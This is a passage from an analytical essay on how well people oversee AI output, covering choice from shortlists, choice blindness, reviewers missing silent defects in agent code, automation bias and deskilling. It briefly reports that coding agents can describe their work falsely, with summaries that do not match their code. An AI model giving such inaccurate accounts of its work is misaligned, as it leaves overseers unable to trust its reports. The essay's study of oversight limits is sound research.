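An engineer choosing from a shortlist is like Poincaré's examiner, who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination, except that the agent screened the engineer's candidates. Poincaré screened his own, after two weeks of failed attempts that he thought were necessary to set his unconscious mind working. He also thought that the rules for choosing were too delicate for any machine to apply. OpenAI's system has since found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which makes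 that hard to believe now.

Suppose a town planner asks an agent for eight routes for a new bus line, and all eight run along the high street. She can pick the quickest without learning whether a route by the river would have been quicker. The agent may never have tried the river, or it may have ruled it out because a bridge there is too low for a bus. A planner who had drawn the routes herself would probably have found out about the bridge. If the council later raised the bridge, she would know to reconsider the river.

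Simonton's version of Campbell's theory helps to explain what the planner with the shortlist misses. He scores how creative an idea is for the person who has it by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

Here p is how readily the idea came to her, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much she knew beforehand about its usefulness. So 1 − p measures originality, and 1 − v measures surprise, or how much she learns by testing the idea. An idea that didn't come readily (p = 0.1), worked well (u = 0.9) and began as an educated guess (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41.

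Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but in the formula a useless idea scores zero for creativity, because u is 0, and can still score high for surprise. When Thomas Edison was looking for a light-bulb filament, many of his test filaments failed, for instance because they didn't last. He could learn from each failure what a filament had to do. Someone who receives only the successful ideas misses these lessons. The classroom experiments on productive failure suggest that people can also learn from seeing other people's failed attempts.

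Ready-made answers may also narrow the ideas people come up with themselves. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice designers used the image generator Midjourney. Their designs were less varied than those of people who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and they often copied visual elements from the AI's pictures. The writer Raj Nandan Sharma, whom Belshaw quotes on his blog, calls picking the best of a machine's outputs "passive selection" and says the role is useful but too small. He prefers active shaping, in which people work within budgets, materials and deadlines and face the consequences of their mistakes.

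### Three bits

Information theory can measure a chooser's contribution in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can identify one of eight candidates, since each question can halve the number remaining, from eight to four to two to one. So a person who chooses one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits.

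She conveys less if other people could have predicted her choice. Suppose the agent lists its best attempt first, and she takes that one nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven. Her choices then convey an average of

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.75 bits.

The table compares the most that a person can convey in several ways.

| What the person does | Possible outcomes | Most it can convey |
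|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject one candidate | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose one of three | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Choose one of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Put eight in order | 40,320 | 15.3 bits |
| Replace one word of a 1,000-word draft with any word from a 50,000-word dictionary | 50 million | 25.6 bits |

Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. By that estimate, a plan of 3,000 letters carries about 3,000 bits. A person who picked it from a list of eight supplied at most three bits by choosing, though she may well have supplied more when she wrote the request.

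These figures measure how much the person influenced the result, not how much she understood. Someone who picks by rolling an eight-sided die conveys the full three bits every time, because nobody can predict her choice. An expert who studies all eight plans and always judges the first one listed to be the best conveys nothing, although she may understand them all.

Small influences can also add up. Suppose a person chooses one of eight designs, asks for eight variations on it, and chooses again. After twenty rounds she may have conveyed 60 bits, enough to single out one possibility among a billion billion. Farmers in Mexico similarly turned teosinte, a wild grass, into maize by choosing which seeds to plant over thousands of years. It would be odd to say that they produced nothing, even though they had never heard of genes and couldn't have explained why the cobs got bigger. So Q3 can be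 false of someone who doesn't understand why her choices worked.

### The reasons people give for a choice

Since a choice alone reveals so little, an employer might ask approvers to explain their choices. But people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) describes a 1970s study in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they talked instead about differences they thought they saw.

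In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

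Wu tried the same thing with AI-written answers, to find out how stable people's preferences between them are. Companies collect such preferences to train language models. Fifty paid volunteers each read twenty pairs of answers, chose the better one in each pair, and explained half of their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. The volunteers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them never objected.

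One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A volunteer chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the volunteer praised that answer as specific and accurate.

These results don't show that people had no reasons for their choices. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the volunteer said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen, so criticising the answer wasn't enough. Some explanations fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they partly remembered it. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Perhaps they had noticed but didn't think it worth mentioning in a short online job.

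The volunteers may also have had only weak preferences. They agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs just 56% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. People notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In experiments on moral and political opinions, they noticed between a third and a half of them. An engineer who had rejected a patch because it left the launcher unchanged would probably notice if someone later showed her that patch as her choice, although none of these experiments tested anyone like her.

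A reason someone gives after choosing is weak evidence of how she chose. It is better evidence if she wrote it down before she saw the candidate answers, or if she can use it to judge a new answer.

### Rating research ideas and carrying them out

Even people with good reasons may choose badly if they can't tell how a plan will turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas with the results when other experts carried the ideas out.

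The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, in which 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote an idea and an AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others. Seventy-nine researchers then rated ideas without knowing their source, and on average they preferred the AI's. For the new study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about a hundred hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers rated the papers, again without knowing which ideas were the AI's. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

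| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

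Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once they had results, reviewers could see that some methods barely beat simpler ones or took a lot of resources to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that almost nobody had mentioned at the idea stage.

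The researchers who carried out the ideas also found that one AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. A reviewer had been impressed that another AI idea proposed having native speakers of several languages judge the results, but the researcher used a language model instead. Researchers made this change to six AI ideas in all and to no human ideas, though leaving those six out didn't change the main finding.

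The early ratings predicted the later ones poorly for human ideas as well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since reviewers disagree a good deal even about finished papers, and different people rated the ideas and the papers. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study can't show how good AI research ideas are now.

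This finding is still a problem for P1, the premise that approvers reliably separate good candidates from bad ones. These raters were experts in the field and took the task seriously, but their scores predicted little about how an idea would do in practice. An approver who ranks plans but never carries one out may not find out that her rankings predict results just as poorly.

### Correcting a draft

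An editor at least adds something of her own to the answer. Agencies have long paid many translators to correct machine translations, a job called post-editing. In 2013 Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning had professional translators put English text into Arabic, French or German, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a machine's draft. The translators worked faster with a draft and produced better translations.

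Antonio Toral compared corrected drafts with fresh translations again in 2019, but looked at style as well as errors. The corrected drafts used simpler language and showed more influence from the language of the original. A likely explanation is that translators fixed what was wrong and left any sentence that was good enough, even if they would never have written it that way. This is a sensible way to correct a draft, but an unchanged sentence is then weak evidence of the translator's own judgement. Neither study tested whether translators understood the original less well when they started from a draft.

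Writers can also take on opinions from a machine's suggestions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

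The researchers set the assistant to argue to some participants that social media was good and to others that it was bad, so it can't have moved both groups closer to the truth. Some participants may still have found its arguments convincing and learned something from them. The participants were writing their own posts, which is more than most approvers do, and they still adopted the assistant's view.

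Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released the best-known experiment on what people remember of AI-assisted writing in 2025. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 15 of the 18 couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and *PAUSE* reports that some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided.

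The evidence for lingering effects is thin, because only 18 people took part in the last session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the findings could be interpreted more conservatively. Remembering an essay's words is also different from understanding its subject, since a mathematician can forget the wording of a proof she understands. The study compared different ways of writing an essay, so it can't show how much people remember of a draft they have edited heavily. The ownership finding does fit Q3, since the ChatGPT users felt less strongly that the essays were theirs.

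### Which edits show understanding

Some edits need much more understanding than others. A surface edit, such as shortening a sentence or renaming a variable, does not change how an answer works. A structural edit changes how the answer works or how its parts depend on each other, and it can be very short. For example, changing "may" to "must" in a contract creates an obligation.

Suppose an agent drafts a proof that there are infinitely many primes that are one less than a multiple of 3, such as 2, 5 and 11. The draft adapts Euclid's proof. It multiplies a list of these primes together, adds 1, and claims that the result must have a new prime factor of the same kind. An editor who corrects the grammar and tidies the notation improves the draft, but the proof is still wrong. With 2, 5 and 11, the method gives 111, which is 3 × 37, and neither factor is one less than a multiple of 3.

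An editor who notices this might try subtracting 1 instead. That gives 109, which is prime but is one more than a multiple of 3, so the proof still fails. Multiplying by 3 before subtracting 1 works. The result is 329, or 7 × 47, and 47 is a new prime of the right kind. To find this edit, the editor has to see that the number itself should be one less than a multiple of 3, just as the similar proof for 4 needed a number one less than a multiple of 4.

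The successful edit adds only a few characters, so the size of an edit doesn't show how much the editor understood. PatchFusion, the program that combined the failed Django patches, made a structural repair by counting which edits recurred. An editor could also copy "multiply by 3" from another candidate without knowing what it was for. She gives much better evidence of understanding if she can say what goes wrong without that step, or use the idea to prove the same result for multiples of 6.

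The Django engineer is hard to classify. Her merged patch was a structural edit, since the repair requires both changes, but she may have combined them only as a precaution. To correct the old test, she had to know that the code should now return None, but she might have learned that from the failing test's error message.

An approver can also produce an answer by working through a finished one. Poincaré wrote that when he repeated a proof he had learned, he felt he could have invented it. He admitted this was often an illusion, but said he still reinvented the proof as he repeated it. He was describing people who grasp the order of the whole argument, rather than those who have memorised the steps one by one.

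Q3 is therefore false for approvers who work out structural edits themselves, reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, or decide what the answer should be before they look. It is close to true for those who pick once from a shortlist and correct the wording. Many people probably do both, so the argument against approvers may apply to an engineer when she picks a patch and fixes its spelling, but not when she reworks it.

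## How well people review AI work, and whether the ability lasts

Someone who approves a machine's answers without reworking them contributes mainly her judgement. The first premise of the argument for approval, P1, is that she can reliably tell good candidates from bad ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* on 36 people who knew at least basic Python, using a coding agent whose work was sometimes flawed.

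### A defect that passes the checks

Each participant had six short tasks, and in each one the agent wrote a single function. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They couldn't move on until the code passed the checks, but the instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality.

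People readily noticed the visible failures but repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The repair rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends a lot on which defects the researchers planted.

The participants mostly didn't know when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had repaired one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they repaired and 3.5 for those they didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Samuel Kaufman and colleagues that found a similar result, and its title calls programmers "poor and overconfident judges" of a kind of AI-generated code.

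### Active but aimless checking

Few of these people simply trusted the agent. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
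| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect after a well-aimed check | 26 |
| Repaired the defect in another way | 2 |

General checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code, often weren't enough. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, some of which were approved, refunded or cancelled, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a participant enters an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the balance should be zero, but the code gives $40. If she tests a cancelled charge instead, the result is correct and she learns nothing about the refunds. To choose the right test, she has to think about what a bill is supposed to do.

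This gives some support to P2, the premise that telling good candidates from bad ones requires understanding what makes them good. Most people who caught a defect had first worked out what could go wrong. Knowing Python also seems to have helped. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used coding agents did no better than people who rarely did. That is a concern for newcomers who learn with AI, because in Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who had used AI lagged behind the others most on questions about finding errors.

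Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and in the second round they repaired 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum, but they were better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it, and there are signs that they were also better at choosing what to check.

People spent almost eleven minutes on the tasks where they repaired a silent defect and under six on the ones where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they made the repair, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

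This experiment comes closer than most to measuring understanding, because participants had to find and repair a planted fault that routine checks miss. But someone who understood the task could still fail through lack of effort. One participant said there was no need to try as hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. Lack of effort is a weaker explanation for the five cases in which people had the evidence but didn't recognise it.

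Another result is more clearly about vigilance. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Their understanding of Python would not fall that far in a few minutes, so a failure probably makes people more careful for a short while. However, only six people were in the second situation, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

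The repair rates also measure only half of P1, because a reliable approver has to accept good work as well as reject bad work. Someone who rewrote every function the agent produced might catch most of the defects but would waste a lot of time rewriting correct functions.

### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

Professionals working on their own projects have more at stake, but they also have more code to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Few watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, and relied on four shortcuts:

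- They judge the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They take passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skim the agent's output, its stated reasons and its summary of the changes, and look closer only if something seems odd.
- They trust the agent when they are out of their depth. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and said the lines "looked legit".

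The agent writes both the plan and the summary, and it can describe its work falsely, as agents did when they diagnosed faults in working patches. Someone who reads only the plan and summary may therefore approve a description that doesn't match the code. Another developer gives the same request to two agents and is more confident when they agree. PatchFusion's success with the Django patches shows that agreement can be good evidence, but two agents can also make the same mistake.

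These shortcuts don't necessarily make people bad at reviewing. Tests catch many faults, and nobody has time to read everything. But the shortcuts let a developer approve good code without knowing why it is good, which is a problem for P2. One interviewee called their understanding of code they hadn't written "very surface level" and said even changing a font size had taken quite a bit of time. Another reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works.

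Some of the developers also do much of the thinking beforehand. They break a large task into small ones, argue with the agent about its plan, or write the few crucial lines themselves and let the agent do the rest. Q3, the premise that approvers produce no answers, is false for people who work this way.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers described how they review, but nobody measured how many faults they missed.

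### Why explanations don't always help

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An obvious remedy is to have the system explain its suggestions so that people can judge the reasons.

Experiments with earlier AI systems gave little support to the idea that explanations help people review AI answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people solve problems with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

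This can look like better judgement. Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and explanations raise both figures by 15 percentage points, to 85% and 65%. The table shows how many of 100 answers she judges correctly.

| | If 80 of the answers are correct | If 50 of the answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 66 | 60 |
| With explanations | 75 | 60 |

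She is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 points. She makes more right decisions in the first column only because she now accepts more of both correct and wrong answers, and most of the answers there are correct. This may be why earlier studies, as Bansal and colleagues note, found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the team.

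The kind of explanation an AI gives affects how well people judge its answers. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares feature-based and example-based explanations. For an estimate of a house's price, a feature-based explanation might list floor area as the most important factor, while an example-based one might show similar houses and what they sold for. In the experiment, feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions and made them rely more on the AI when it was wrong. People did better with examples, perhaps because they had something to compare the prediction with.

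Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which people can find persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including its incorrect ones. Companies often train these models on human approval, which can make them more convincing without making them more correct.

Two other features of the answers did help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on incorrect answers. When an answer included clickable sources, they relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Unlike the shift in the table, these changes show better judgment, but they needn't involve much understanding. A reader can notice that two sentences conflict, or that a source gives a different date, without understanding why the correct answer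 is correct.

People can also protect themselves from a persuasive answer by thinking about the problem before they see the answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think harder, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People who used these designs accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people given simple explanations, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

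So P1 is false as a general claim, though it can be true under favourable conditions. People review AI work fairly well when failures are visible, when they have time to think, or when they know where to look. They do badly when the work is plausible and routine checks don't cover its faults.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An approver who judges well today may no longer do so in five years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft where computers had taken over much of the control from human operators.

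She argues that designers automate a plant partly because they think operators are unreliable, but that the designers' own mistakes can become a major source of trouble. Designers also leave operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators' remaining job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep her attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

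The operator is also badly prepared to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the plant may have lost hers. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is seldom used. She may not know what state the plant is in, since she hasn't been controlling it. She takes over only when something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than she did when she ran the plant every day.

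Even an alert and skilful operator may be unable to judge a computer's decisions. If designers use the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow each decision as the computer makes it. She can only check whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring the computer is then an impossible task for a person.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor automatic plants had once run them by hand, so they relied on skills that later operators would never have a chance to acquire. She argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. If that was impossible, they should practise on a simulator, although it could not reproduce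 faults that nobody had foreseen.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's reasoning applies to AI agents, and parts of it fit the Django engineer. She too gets the cases that the agent couldn't handle, and if she learned to program before she had an agent, she relies on skills that a newcomer may lack. But she can spend an afternoon on a doubtful patch, whereas an operator may have only minutes. Her task is also not always impossible, since some answers are as easy to check as 83 times 97.

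### Endoscopists with and without AI

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from general findings about skill and attention. The most widely discussed measurement of AI's effect on experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

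Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

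Budzyń and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their study. It was observational, so endoscopists were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The decline was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, where some fall back towards the average was likely anyway.

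Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is lower than their rate before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. But the rates with and without AI would also both be low if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London likewise advised caution about blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way, and calls Budzyń and colleagues' result an early signal.

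A Norwegian trial later found a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish rates.

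| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, and that gain remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers found that the odds of finding a polyp without AI were about the same in the last phase as in the first. The less experienced group's unadjusted rate looks higher in the last phase, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few of those examinations.

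Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. AI may make people less attentive only while they keep using it. But the Norwegian study has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that the study could have missed a modest change, and these doctors had also had about two years to improve through ordinary practice. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

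Trainees may even gain from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined the later independent work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI.

All these studies measure how well people spot growths, which depends on attention and a trained eye. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their endoscopists may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. Someone can look less carefully and still understand what an adenoma is and why it matters. The results therefore bear more on Bainbridge's point about watching than on whether approvers lose their understanding.

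### Accountants who lost their software

A case from accounting comes closer to showing a loss of understanding. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software to handle fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. When the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that the accountants had lost much of their ability to do the work themselves.

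For example, a company might buy a machine for $10,000 and spread the cost evenly over five years, recording $2,000 a year. After three years the machine is worth $4,000 on its books, so if the company sells it for $5,000, the accountant records a gain of $1,000. Someone who understands this can also work out that if the cost had been spread over ten years, the machine would still be worth $7,000 on the books and the same sale would be a loss of $2,000. Someone who has only ever accepted the software's figures might not be able to work that out.

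Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. As people rely on automation, they become complacent, pay less attention to what they are doing, and stop maintaining their skills and assessing the output. Their skills then weaken, so they rely on the automation even more. Workers and their managers may not notice while the software keeps working. An employer checking for this would therefore learn more by asking people to explain work they have approved than by asking whether they still understand it.

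The study covers one firm, and the researchers reconstructed much of the process afterwards, without testing the accountants before they had the software. But it is about people losing the ability to do and explain a task, whereas the colonoscopy studies are about people noticing less.

### Go players who got better

Human skill at the board game Go improved after machines overtook people. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the moves a program would have chosen. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played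 more previously unrecorded moves, and these became more closely associated with good decisions.

Part of the improvement could have come from memorising the openings the programs play most often, and a record of moves can't show how anyone practised. The strength of a player's moves also measures performance rather than understanding, since she might copy a move without knowing what it is for. But opponents soon leave the memorised lines, and she then has to work out what to do in a position she hasn't studied, so good play is at least indirect evidence of understanding, much like success on a transfer test.

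Go players choose every move in a tournament without a program's help, so they keep producing answers of their own. Afterwards they can use a program to see which moves reduced their chance of winning and compare those moves with the program's choices. They can then try a new idea in their next game and find out whether it works. An engineer who passively accepts a patch because the tests pass has no choice of her own to compare with the agent's, and she may never hear about the patch again.

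These cases fit the second half of Q2, which says that people keep the ability to rework and adapt answers only by producing answers. The Go players kept producing moves and improved, while the accountants stopped doing the work and lost the ability. But neither case shows that producing answers is the only way to keep that ability. The accountants had also stopped assessing the software's output, and the players also studied the programs' moves, so we can't tell how much either outcome depended on producing answers.

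To find out, researchers would need to follow people who stop producing answers but still examine a machine's answers closely, and test them without the machine a year or more later. None of these studies includes such a group. The studies give good reason to expect that an engineer who neither writes nor examines code will lose some of her ability, possibly without noticing. But they don't show that the same will happen to an engineer who lets an agent write every patch but works out for herself, each time, why the console failed.

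## Whose understanding oversight needs, and how it could be required

If an engineer no longer understands Django well, it may not matter much as long as someone else on her team still does. The colleague who merges her patch doesn't diagnose the fault again, and her manager may not read Python. It therefore makes sense to ask which approvers need to understand the problem before asking how to make them understand it.

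### Relying on colleagues

Scientists have long depended on one another's word. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors on how long certain subatomic particles last. No single author could have done the experiment alone, and many of them couldn't have said how the others had arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that either the group knew the result and no individual did, or a person can know something through other people without having the evidence herself.

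Understanding seems harder than knowledge to get from other people, as the boy who heard about the faulty wiring suggests. But a group might still understand something when each member understands only part of it. One engineer may know how PostgreSQL gets its settings and another how Django launches programs, and together they could explain a fault that neither could explain alone. Boyd, who described the boxer and her left-handed opponent, also contrasts two views of group understanding: that a group understands only if most or all of its members do, and that it can understand even if they don't. An employer could reasonably settle for the second kind of understanding, provided the two engineers talk to each other.

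The arrangement breaks down when everybody defers. Suppose the engineer accepts a patch because the agent's summary is clear, her colleague merges it because she approved it, and their manager releases it because both signed off. Each has a fairly good reason to trust the one before, but none of them has looked into why the console failed, whereas in Hardwig's example somebody had worked out every number.

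Deferring also wastes the extra reviewers. If three people each miss 60% of subtle faults and review independently, the team misses only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If two of them follow the first, the team misses 60%. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so independent review helps less than this.

### Counting the machine as part of the mind

Perhaps the engineer and her agent should count as one thinker. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that include resources outside the brain. If so, testing the engineer with her agent switched off may be a mistake, much like testing an accountant without pen and paper.

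The best-known example of an extended mind is a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would remember. *Enacting Media* gives the usual conditions for counting such a device as part of someone's mind, including that it is reliable and accessible and that the person can trust it. Clark and David Chalmers, who introduced Otto in 1998, also noted that he automatically accepts what he reads in the notebook, as other people accept their own memories.

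That last condition is a problem for oversight. An engineer who accepts whatever her agent tells her fully meets it, but she approves the agent's answers without checking them. If she questions the answers, she is overseeing the agent, but then the agent is less like Otto's notebook and more like a colleague. The agent might deserve her trust, and the pair might do excellent work, but somebody who wants to know whether the agent has made a mistake needs a judgement that doesn't come from the agent.

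*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes theories of the extended mind, which concern when an outside resource belongs to an individual's mind, from related theories of distributed cognition, which concern how people, tools and established practices share the work of thinking. The second approach is more useful here because an employer can apply it without deciding where anyone's mind ends, by asking who or what would detect an error by the agent.

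### Knowing what the answer is for

Alternatively, an approver may need to understand only the purpose. Lumbroso describes having AI systems build an entire mobile app. He knew what the app had to let people do and why, but he didn't know the programming language or the architecture, and he never needed to read the code. He could try each task in his specification, and the AI systems sent him screenshots along with their reasons for each choice. When the text on one screen was too small, he explained that people had to be able to take in that screen within a second, and he could judge later choices by the same principle.

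In the terms used for the Django fault, he understood the problem but not why the answer worked. Much ordinary management is like this. A restaurant owner, for example, can run a good kitchen without knowing how to repair the ovens.

Lumbroso acknowledges that he could verify the reasons that concerned the app's purpose, but could only read and challenge those that concerned the code, which somebody else would have had to verify. He presents the app as an illustration and reported on it himself, so we can't tell from it how often this way of working succeeds.

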